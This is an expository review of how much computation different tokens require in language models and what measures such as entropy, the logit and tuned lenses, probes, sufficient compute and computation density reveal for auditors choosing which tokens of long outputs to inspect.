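# Uneven computational difficulty across tokens and the auditing of language model output

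## How a language model produces text, and three meanings of a difficult token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this one piece at a time. In most current designs, it does about the same amount of arithmetic for every piece, even though some pieces are much harder to predict than others. For example, "America" is easy to predict after "the United States of", but predicting the number after "12 × 17 =" requires a multiplication.

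Much of the research on this unevenness aims to make models cheaper to run. Du, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does a Token Cost?* that several established ways of speeding up a model are based on the premise that much of its computation is unnecessary. The unevenness also matters for auditing, which means inspecting a generated text, or the model's internal states while it wrote the text, for errors or unwanted behaviour. An auditor who cannot check everything must choose where to look, and the difficult tokens are an obvious candidate. However, "difficult" can refer to the computation a token needs, the model's uncertainty about it, or its influence on how the text turns out.

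### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most common words are single tokens. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A model that works this way never deletes what it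 has written. If it writes a wrong number, that number stays in the text on which every later prediction depends, and the model can only correct it further on.

Users can adjust how random the sampling is through a setting called temperature. The system divides the model's raw scores for the tokens (logits) by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and one above 1 spreads it more evenly.

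### Inside one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token probabilities. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates that list at each of a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

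Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state entering layer l, and Fₗ is the function that layer has learned. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the update into an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the state at a single position. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix W to get one logit per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

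How much arithmetic is this? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give an approximation for the cost of one token:

cost ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (width)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and token positions. Width is the length of the hidden state. For the largest GPT-2, N is about 1.47 billion, so the first term is 2.9 billion operations. With 1,024 tokens of context, the second adds about 0.16 billion, or 5 per cent. The second term grows with the context, and in a model of that width it would equal the first at 19,200 tokens. A token late in a long text therefore takes more computation than one near the start. But the formula does not depend on what the text is about, so a hard token takes no more computation than an easy one at the same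 position.

Some language models vary the amount of computation they use for each token. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) lists designs that stop early once an intermediate prediction has high confidence, choose which layers to run for each token, or loop one block of layers and learn when to halt. Most large models still use a fixed amount of computation per token, according to the paper.

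A model that does a fixed amount of computation per token can still use more on a hard question by writing more tokens. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For 12 × 17, it might write that 12 × 10 is 120, that 12 × 7 is 84, and that the sum is 204. Each written step becomes input to later forward passes, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation. Reasoning models are language models trained to write such steps at length, and the resulting text is called a reasoning trace. *CODA* (2026), a work on adaptive reasoning, accordingly uses the number of generated tokens as a practical proxy for computation. This count covers the whole question, however, and doesn't show where in the trace the hard steps are.

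### Entropy and surprisal

The idea that some parts of a text are harder to predict than others long predates neural language models. Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a passage letter by letter, correcting them when they were wrong. In the sample game that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the corrections are concentrated at the beginnings of words, because the first few letters often make the rest of a word obvious.

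For a language model the natural measure of this is entropy, which expresses how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens. If token v has probability p(v), then

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a position where only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes about 0.03 and the other three about 0.046 each, for a total of roughly 0.17 nats. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 the total is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum for four options, which is ln 4, or 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy makes these figures easier to picture. The first position is about as open as a choice among 1.2 equally likely tokens, and the second among 3.6.

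Surprisal is the related measure for a token that actually appears:

s(v) = −ln p(v)

In the lopsided example, the favourite has a surprisal of 0.03 nats and each of the outsiders has 4.6. Entropy is the average surprisal expected before the draw, so when an outsider is drawn, the surprisal is very high even though the entropy was low. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy belongs to the distribution at a position and not to the word drawn from it. The word "since" may appear at a position with high entropy in one sentence and at a position with almost none in the next.

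Both quantities describe the model's probabilities, which may be badly wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it with entropy close to zero.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Entropy comes from the end of the forward pass and gives no hint of how the prediction took shape on the way up. There is a simple trick for finding out. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the state halfway up has the same format as the final one. One can take it out early, skip the remaining layers and apply the final conversion to it directly. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described this in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens:

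LogitLens(hₗ) = W · Norm(hₗ)

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the result into a provisional prediction. In an example from teaching material by the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, the predictions for the word after "Miles Davis plays the", read at progressively higher layers of the network, are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" again and finally "trumpet".

A language model may need most of its layers to predict a token that is obvious to a reader. The 2020 post includes a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it up to the word "say", so a reader can easily guess the next word. GPT-2 also gets it right, but "plasma" becomes its top guess only in the very last layers.

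The logit lens works passably on GPT-2 and poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give two reasons. Skipping the later layers amounts to setting their updates to zero, whereas in a real model those updates may average to something quite different. And the same feature may be represented differently from one layer to the next, so that the final conversion misreads an early state. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

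TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ are trained to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q) for distributions p and q, which is zero when the two agree. Since the target is the model's own output and not the correct answer, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, prefer this lens to the logit lens because it decodes early layers more faithfully.

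Researchers can use either lens to measure a token's settling depth, the first layer at which the provisional prediction comes close to the final one. But a lens shows only the part of a hidden state that translates into next-token predictions, and nostalgebraist warned from the start that the state probably contains other information too.

### Probes and their scores

Researchers train a probe to read other properties from a hidden state, such as whether the current sentence is false. They collect labeled texts, record the model's hidden states on them, and fit a small classifier to predict the labels from those states. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, passed through a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can then score every token as the model writes it.

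Unlike a lens, a probe needs someone to choose its labels. Course notes from the Bau Lab caution that a probe's results may not reflect what the model itself does with the information, and Belrose and colleagues also note that a probe can learn features unrelated to how the model performs its task. For example, if all the false sentences in the training set are short, the probe may have learned only to detect short sentences.

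The usual score for a probe or other detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector of false sentences scores two false sentences 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The false sentence scores higher in five of the six pairings of a false sentence with a true one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

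A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when faulty tokens are rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 tokens are faulty, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other tokens would normally have an AUROC above 0.9. It would flag about 5,100 tokens, of which only 90 would be faulty.

### Computation needed, uncertainty and influence

Computation needed is the least arithmetic that would have been enough to predict the token. Running one model cannot reveal it, because the model does the same amount of arithmetic whether the token needs a little or a lot. Du and colleagues therefore compare models of different sizes, and define a token's sufficient compute as the least compute used by any model in their panel that predicts it correctly from the same preceding text. Any such measure is a proxy. Moosa and colleagues point out that the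 true difficulty of a token in ordinary language is not observable, so they use artificial tasks where the experimenter sets the difficulty.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A token's influence on the outcome depends on whether a different token in its place would have led to a different ending. Researchers estimate this influence by resampling, which means generating many continuations from the same point and counting how often each ending occurs.

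When a capable model computes 12 × 17 without written steps, it may put 99 per cent of its probability on 204, so the entropy is close to zero. Yet a much smaller model might well get the product wrong, and in the capable model the right answer may emerge only in late layers. The entropy is low because it is measured after the computation has settled the answer. If the rest of the solution uses the product, the token is also influential, since an error such as 214 would carry through to the final answer.

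Suppose a model is about to state the next step of an argument and assigns "So" and "Therefore" a probability of one half each. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is just above the cut-off of 0.672 that Wang and colleagues use to define high-entropy tokens. But the argument continues in the same way after either word, so an auditor would learn nothing from examining this token.

A token can also take little computation and be predicted with high confidence, yet strongly affect what follows. For example, a model with access to someone's files, asked to tidy a folder, might begin its command with "delete" when the user wanted "archive". It may give "delete" a probability of 0.98, and a small model might have written the same word, but what happens to the files depends on it. A token's influence also depends on what the model does next. If the model notices a mistake two sentences later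 and repairs it, even a serious mistake has little effect on the outcome.

Researchers do not always use separate terms for these properties. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because words such as "however" and "suppose" often open different lines of reasoning. In a stricter sense, a forking token is one whose replacement demonstrably changes the distribution of outcomes. High entropy makes such a change possible but does not establish it, since probability can be split between words such as "So" and "Therefore" that lead to similar outcomes.

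### The auditor's problem

A reasoning trace may run to 20,000 tokens. An auditor who has time to examine only 200 of them (one per cent) closely has to choose them by some marker, meaning any measured quantity used to pick out tokens for inspection.

The markers differ greatly in the computation and access they require. Entropy takes almost no extra computation for anyone with access to the model's full probabilities. A lens or a probe requires the hidden states, which outsiders usually cannot get for a commercial model. Measuring sufficient compute requires running several other models over the same text. Resampling is the most direct test of influence, but it takes by far the most computation. With 100 continuations from every position of a 1,000-token text, the model would have to generate about 50 million tokens.

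A marker that is easy to compute also may not identify the tokens an auditor is looking for. An auditor looking for arithmetic errors has reason to care about how much computation a token needs, while one looking for guesswork has reason to care about the model's uncertainty. For the "delete" command, an auditor who inspected only the high-entropy positions would miss the word that mattered.

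## Measuring how much computation a token needs

A standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, does nearly the same arithmetic for every token. A statement like "10 per cent of the tokens carry most of the computation" must therefore describe how much of that arithmetic was necessary, not how much the model performed.

Measuring how much computation a token needs requires a smaller computation for comparison and a rule for deciding whether its result is good enough. Researchers have chosen both in different ways, and their choices strongly affect the results. By one measure, a small fraction of tokens accounts for most of the computation, while by another, a model uses most of its network most of the time. Researchers designed all the measures below to capture the computation needed, but some also reflect uncertainty.

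The idea of measuring how much computation a token needs comes from methods for making models faster. Early exit skips a token's remaining layers once an intermediate prediction is confident enough. In mixture-of-depths, a small learned router picks which tokens a layer processes, and the rest skip that layer unchanged. Speculative decoding keeps the large model as it is and adds a small model that drafts several tokens ahead. The large model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects.

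### Settling depth

The cheaper computation can be the same model, cut short. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the logit lens to get a provisional prediction at every layer, and measure how far each one is from the final prediction. Their measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p is the final distribution, q is the distribution at the layer in question, and H is entropy. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no token in common. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues call a token a deep-thinking token if its settling depth is layer 0.85L (rounded up) or later in a model of L layers. The deep-thinking ratio of a text is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking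 tokens.

In an invented model with ten layers, tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count as deep, because 0.85 × 10 is 8.5. The model writes "12 × 17 is 204, so", and its final prediction gives each of the three words below a probability of almost 1. The table shows each layer's divergence from that final prediction.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
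| "is" | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "204" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "so" | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0 |

"Is" settles at layer 3 and "204" at layer 9. "So" also gets a settling depth of 3, even though the prediction changes to another word at layer 4 and doesn't change back until layer 9. Of the three tokens, only "204" is deep, so the ratio is 0.33.

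*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the top token must match the final one at the settling layer and every layer after it. Under this definition, "So" would settle at layer 9 as well. Chen and colleagues include a running minimum in their formula to enforce what they call a strict notion of settling. This doesn't change the layer at which a token settles, because the running minimum first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself.

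The threshold is lenient too. Chen and colleagues also try a value of 0.75, which only makes sense if they use logarithms to base 2. On that scale, when the final layer gives one token a probability of essentially 1, an earlier layer counts as close once it gives that token a probability of about 0.3, even though another token may still be well ahead. With these settings, settling depth marks the layer at which the eventual token becomes a serious candidate, which can be some layers before it becomes the most likely.

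Late settling shows that the model needed its late layers only if the lens reads the earlier layers properly, and the logit lens reads them poorly in several models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that the lens is correlational, since decoding a token from a layer does not test what role that token plays in the computation. A tuned lens would probably give earlier settling depths, because it is trained to anticipate the final prediction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) keeps to the logit lens for this reason, since it asks how close a layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, not what later layers would compute from it. Either choice is defensible, but a settling depth of 9 means only that nine layers were enough for the lens used, and a better lens might have found "204" at layer 6.

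### Sufficient compute

Du and colleagues look for the cheaper computation in other models. They first have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, write four answers to each problem, and keep the first that passes an automatic check. This reference answer then goes to a panel of fifteen models. At every position, each model sees the problem and the reference text so far, and succeeds if its most probable next token is the one in the reference. In symbols, the sufficient compute of the token at position t is:

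d(t) = min { cₖ(t) : model k's top prediction at t is the reference token }

The quantity cₖ(t) is the number of arithmetic operations model k uses to make one prediction. If a model gets one token wrong, the error does not affect later predictions, because the model predicts each token from the reference text.

The panel contains seven Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), four OLMo-2 models (1 to 32 billion) and four Qwen models further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 32 billion). Du and colleagues calculate how much computation each token needs separately for each group, using 1,800 reference answers to school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming tasks (HumanEval).

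The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reproduces 92 to 95 per cent of the tokens, and the smallest models of the other two groups reproduce 89 to 92 per cent. In all three groups, the 10 per cent of tokens that need the most compute account for 64 to 80 per cent of the estimated total.

That last figure depends partly on the difference in size between the models and partly on an assumption. Measured by parameter count, the largest Qwen model uses 144 times as much computation per token as the smallest, so one token that needs the largest model takes more computation than 99 that need only the smallest. The assumption concerns "unresolved" tokens, which no model in the group reproduces and which therefore have no measured computation. Du and colleagues assign each of them twice the computation of the group's largest model, and state that this is a convention for drawing the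 curves. They also publish the shares with unresolved tokens left out. The ranges below cover the three benchmarks.

| Group | Unresolved tokens | Share of compute, top 1% | Share, top 10% | Share, top 10%, without unresolved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.1–0.8% | 53–60% | 64–80% | 51–60% |
| OLMo-2 | 2.1–3.0% | 16–20% | 64–69% | 40–44% |
| R1-distilled | 3.6–5.7% | 11–15% | 67–75% | 26–32% |

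The published shares imply that about two thirds of the estimated compute for the R1-distilled models on GSM8K comes from the convention rather than measurement. For these models, 5.7 per cent of tokens are unresolved. Each is assigned about the same amount of compute, more than any resolved token, so the top 1 per cent of tokens are all unresolved. That 1 per cent accounts for 11.5 per cent of the total, so all the unresolved tokens together account for about 5.7 × 11.5, or 66 per cent. For the Qwen models on the same benchmark, unresolved tokens account for about half of the total, although they make up less than 1 per cent of tokens.

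The same arithmetic explains why the top 1 per cent's share of compute differs so much between groups. In the OLMo-2 and R1-distilled groups, the top 1 per cent consists entirely of unresolved tokens that each take roughly the same amount of compute, which limits its share. The Qwen group has few unresolved tokens and a much wider range of compute per token. These results do not show that 1 per cent of tokens generally take more than half of the compute. There is better evidence that the top 10 per cent take more than a proportional share. Even without the unresolved tokens, they take between 26 and 60 per cent of the compute, compared with 10 per cent if every token needed the same amount.

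Unresolved tokens are also probably not always hard. The 72-billion-parameter model generated the references by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so it sometimes drew a token other than the one it ranked first. Suppose it gave "So" a probability of 0.6 and "Therefore" 0.4, and drew "Therefore". Every model in the panel, including the one that generated the text, might rank "So" first. The position would then fall in the highest-compute class, even though either word would have done. In such cases, sufficient compute reflects uncertainty about wording. Du and colleagues acknowledge that requiring exact reproduction rules out other valid wordings. They also describe their measure as an upper bound, since adding another model to the panel can lower a token's sufficient compute but never raise it.

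A small model that reproduces 95 per cent of an answer's tokens might not have been able to write the answer itself. The 0.5-billion-parameter model solves 28 per cent of the MATH-500 problems on its own, against 69 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter model. A later section covers what happens when the smaller model takes over partway through an answer.

Still, knowing where the small model agrees with the large one is useful. Du and colleagues built a system that uses the 0.5-billion model at those positions and the 72-billion model everywhere else. It solved 69.6 per cent of the problems at a projected 5.1 seconds per answer. The usual alternative is to call the large model whenever the small one has low confidence in its next token, and the most accurate version of that solved 68.4 per cent at 7.6 seconds. The small model's confidence is evidently an imperfect guide to where it is good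 enough. In speculative decoding, using the positions of agreement raised the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepted from 60 to 89 per cent. No practical system could do this, because finding those positions requires an answer that the large model has already generated. The experiment shows how much could be gained by predicting them.

### Computation density

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model can be removed before its prediction changes. It treats a forward pass as a graph whose nodes are hidden states and whose edges are the contributions that flow between them: what an attention head carries from one token to another, what a feed-forward block adds, and what a layer passes on unchanged. The method uses the size of the vector on an edge as a measure of the edge's importance. Working backwards from the output, it keeps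 the edges above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Repeating this with fifteen thresholds gives fifteen versions of the model, which keep anywhere from a few edges to nearly all of them.

For each version, the researchers compare the next-token distribution with that of the intact model. The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary. If ε(s) is the error with a fraction s of the edges in place, the computation density is the area under the curve:

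ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(s) ds

If the error falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density is 0.5. If it falls in a straight line to 0.1 with the first 30 per cent of the edges, then in another straight line to 0 with the rest, the density is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.2.

Kervadec and colleagues ran this on thirteen models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text of about twenty words each. In OLMo2-7B the average error falls roughly in a straight line, and the other models behave similarly. No small core of edges accounts for nearly all the computation. But the individual fragments differ widely. One has a density of 0.8 and needs almost the whole graph. It contains a sentence about the history of mathematics in social analysis, ending "dates back to the 17th century", followed by the single word "Then".

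Computation can be dense on average and still vary between fragments. The densities form something close to a bell curve around middling values. Some of the variation comes from the text itself, with some fragments requiring more computation than others across models. When Kervadec and colleagues ranked the fragments by density in each model and compared the rankings, the correlation between two models averaged 0.48.

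A model can need most of its edges even though a model with 0.5 billion parameters can reproduce more than nine tokens in ten, because the two findings rest on different texts and different standards of success. Du and colleagues require only that the top token be correct. In OLMo2-7B, about 30 per cent of the edges are typically enough for that, while the rest of the distribution is still far off. Researchers who judge a pruned model by its top token or its score on a task will therefore find that much less of the model is necessary.

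A small model has had to learn to make easy predictions with few parameters. A large model has not had to, and may spread an easy prediction over its whole network. So a token may need little computation, in the sense that a small model can predict it, yet depend on most of the edges in the model that generated it. Comparing models seems more useful for an auditor who wants to know which tokens are intrinsically hard, while density is more relevant to finding which parts of a given model produced a token.

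The densities may also be too high, because ranking edges by size may not find the smallest sufficient set, and setting an edge to zero can push the rest of the network into states that never occurred in training. Kervadec and colleagues mention both problems. They also report that density correlates positively with the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, in every model. The correlations are only 0.06 to 0.28, so entropy is a poor substitute for how much computation a token needs, at least on this measure.

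### Multiple token divergence

Some recent models have an extra prediction head, a shallow module (often a single transformer layer) that predicts an upcoming token. It is used mainly for speculative decoding and to improve training. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide et al., 2025) uses it to measure how much the main layers contribute to each prediction. The head receives the main model's last hidden state from the previous position and the newest token, but not the main layers' output for that token. If its prediction still agrees with the full model's, the main layers have added little at this step.

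The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), with the full model's distribution as p and the head's as q.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the head predicts 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.01 nats. If it predicts 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.79 nats.

The best evidence that this measure separates computation from uncertainty comes from small models that Herrmann and colleagues trained on artificial tasks whose difficulty they knew in advance. The divergence was low on random tokens, which are as unpredictable as tokens can be, because a shallow head can predict that any token might come next just as well as a deep network can. The divergence was high when the model had to infer the rules of an unfamiliar formal language from the preceding text. It also rose with the complexity of those rules, with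 a correlation of 0.52 after the researchers controlled for surprisal.

The effect is weaker in ordinary models. On the MATH collection of competition problems, which has five levels of difficulty, MiMo-7B's divergence tended to be higher on solutions to harder problems (correlation 0.18), while its average surprisal tended to be lower (correlation −0.25). The text of harder solutions was, if anything, easier to predict, but the shallow head's predictions differed more from the full model's.

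The result depends on how capable the head is. A very strong one would match the full model everywhere and bring the divergence to zero, while a very weak one would add little to what surprisal already shows. Herrmann and colleagues trained heads of one, two and three layers for another model, Mistral 7B. The average divergence fell from 0.55 to 0.43 as the head grew, but its relation to difficulty stayed about the same. The measure also leaves out work the full model did at earlier positions, because the head starts from a hidden state that the full model has computed. If the model has worked out 204 several tokens before writing it, the token "204" may get a low score.

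### Do correct answers take more computation?

Several of these researchers also tested whether their measures distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues find that a higher deep-thinking ratio is associated with higher accuracy, while Herrmann and colleagues find that correct answers have a lower divergence. If both quantities measure computation per token, these findings seem to conflict, because the first suggests that correct answers take more computation and the second suggests that they take less.

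Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations on four sets of hard problems, three from mathematics competitions and one of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five bins by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. The 32 correlations average 0.687. Two are negative (−0.19 and −0.66), both on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Answer length has an average correlation with accuracy of −0.594, so longer answers are usually less accurate. The model's certainty about its tokens, measured as negative entropy, has an average correlation of 0.571, not far below that of the deep-thinking ratio.

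By the ordinary test, a correlation over five points has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and 12 of the 32 do. Binning also hides how much individual answers vary. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) shows this with a related measure, the layer at which the entropy of the provisional prediction first drops below 0.25 nats, averaged over an answer. On MATH-500, accuracy climbs steadily from 0.17 in the lowest bin to 0.41 in the highest, but as a detector of correct answers the same measure has an AUROC of only about 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

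Length probably explains part of the correlation. Chen and colleagues print two answers to one geometry problem. The correct answer has 3,725 tokens and a deep-thinking ratio of 19.0 per cent, while the incorrect one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent. The correct answer therefore contains about 700 deep-thinking tokens and the incorrect one about 3,850. The incorrect answer has the lower ratio because its number of other tokens is larger by an even greater factor.

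Similarly, when the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B is raised from low to medium to high, its accuracy rises but its deep-thinking ratio falls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. They caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings.

Comparing answers of similar length can show whether length is the whole explanation. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) makes this comparison for another internal measure, which tracks how much the hidden state changes from one token to the next and gives more weight to the layers that transform it most. Correct answers had larger changes. On MATH-500 with one model, this was also true among answers of similar length, so brevity doesn't fully explain the signal there. The effect was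 clear in reasoning models and much weaker in the two other models tested, which suggests that the type of model matters.

Chen and colleagues also used their ratio to select answers. They generated 48 answers per question and took a majority vote among the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this scored 94.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, against 92.7 per cent for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. The gain in accuracy is smaller than one question out of thirty. The token saving comes from computing the ratio on only the first 50 tokens of each answer. It is odd that 50 tokens are enough if the ratio measures effort on the hard steps, because by then a model has typically done little more than restate the problem. Perhaps answers that will turn out well already differ at the start, or perhaps the ratio reflects a writing style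 associated with success.

Herrmann and colleagues compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the results. On the MATH problems, picking the answer with the lower divergence finds the correct one 67.1 per cent of the time, and picking the one with the lower surprisal finds it 73.3 per cent of the time. The two quantities are correlated, so surprisal may account for some of the divergence's accuracy. When both are lower for the same answer, that answer is correct 80.4 per cent of the time, which Herrmann and colleagues take as a sign that the divergence adds information beyond surprisal. This doesn't quite follow, because pairs on which two correlated measures agree tend to be the clear-cut ones, and surprisal alone would probably also be more accurate on those pairs than overall.

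PHi loss, an earlier measure by some of the same researchers, gave the opposite result. It tracks how much new information enters a model's internal state at each token, and in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, correct answers had higher PHi loss. Herrmann and colleagues hypothesize that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it, so extra computation is a bad sign in the first kind of model and a good sign in the second. The hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly yet.

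The sign of the correlation may also depend on the formula. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, using the same model and problems, the correlation with accuracy on the 2025 AIME went from 0.87 to −0.70. They attribute this to numerical instability, since early layers spread their probability over many tokens that have almost no probability in the final layer. Multiple token divergence compares different distributions, so this explanation may not apply to it. But if changing the formula can reverse the sign, the sign is weak evidence about whether good reasoning takes more computation. Before using either measure to flag suspect answers, an auditor would have to establish whether high or low values are associated with errors for the particular model and settings.

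## Which tokens need the most computation

The tokens that take the most computation include the first tokens of recalled names, rare words, the results of calculations and the symbols that state an answer. Most of this evidence concerns the computation needed, though some of it also reflects uncertainty. There is weaker evidence on whether correct answers take more computation than incorrect ones, and that question is unsettled.

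### Names and other recalled facts

The most detailed results concern facts whose answers take several tokens. Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, to give models unfinished sentences such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which a model should complete with "New York City". They used the tuned lens to rank the possible next tokens at every layer, and recorded the earliest layer at which each answer token ranked first.

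In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer reached the top rank around layers 27, 20 and 12. Single-token answers reached it around layer 15, and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. In Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers, single-token answers reached it around layer 20, and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25.

Gupta and colleagues ran the same analysis on ordinary Wikipedia text, with 100,000 text openings for each part of speech. Determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5, and prepositions and punctuation also reached it early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did not reach it until about layer 20.

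Part of this gap arises because early layers favour common words almost regardless of the text. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens, which make up only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of these early guesses change by the last layer. When the final word is "the", the early guess was right mainly because "the" is common, not because of the context. To discount such lucky guesses, Gupta and colleagues also recorded when each token entered the top rank for the last time, and found a similar pattern.

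They then ran an early-exit check, counting how often the top prediction at an intermediate layer matched the model's final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. The last tokens of two- and three-token answers also matched much more often in early layers than the first tokens did. However, the check decodes the early layers with the same tuned lens, so it cannot detect the lens's errors. It also counts lucky guesses as successes, whereas a system that actually stopped at layer 10 would need a way to identify reliable predictions.

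The four models tested (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) are also old, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. The averages for successive tokens come from different sets of facts. In Pythia, the averages for the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers are based on 409, 846 and 924 prompts. And because the lens is trained mostly on frequent tokens, it may detect a rare name only in a later layer than the one where the hidden state first contains it. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common early prediction. This is good evidence that the early guesses are real, but it doesn't test how well the lens detects rare names.

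The main results include only correct answers, which is their most important limit for an auditor. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues examine wrong answers, using another language model to mark where each one ends. Later tokens still needed fewer layers than first tokens, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than single-token answers, perhaps because recalling a wrong fact takes less computation. The extra depth at the start of a long name may therefore be missing in the cases an auditor most wants to find.

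### Why a first token may take more computation

The first token of a name selects one entity among many and largely determines the tokens that follow. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", there are few sensible ways to continue the name. This could explain why the layer falls from 27 to 12 over an answer.

It does not explain why the first token of a long answer emerges later than a single-token answer, even though both require selecting an entity. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model must anticipate the rest of a long name before starting it. A simpler explanation may be that the longer names are harder to recall. They are probably rarer, since common words are usually single tokens, and the comparison does not control for this.

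Models carry some information about tokens they have not yet written. *Future Lens* (2023) reports that a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, contains information about outputs more than one token ahead. In one example, the hidden state at the word "from" already let the researchers decode "Back to the Future". They hypothesize that such decoding may work especially well for names. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), later work found little of this information in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

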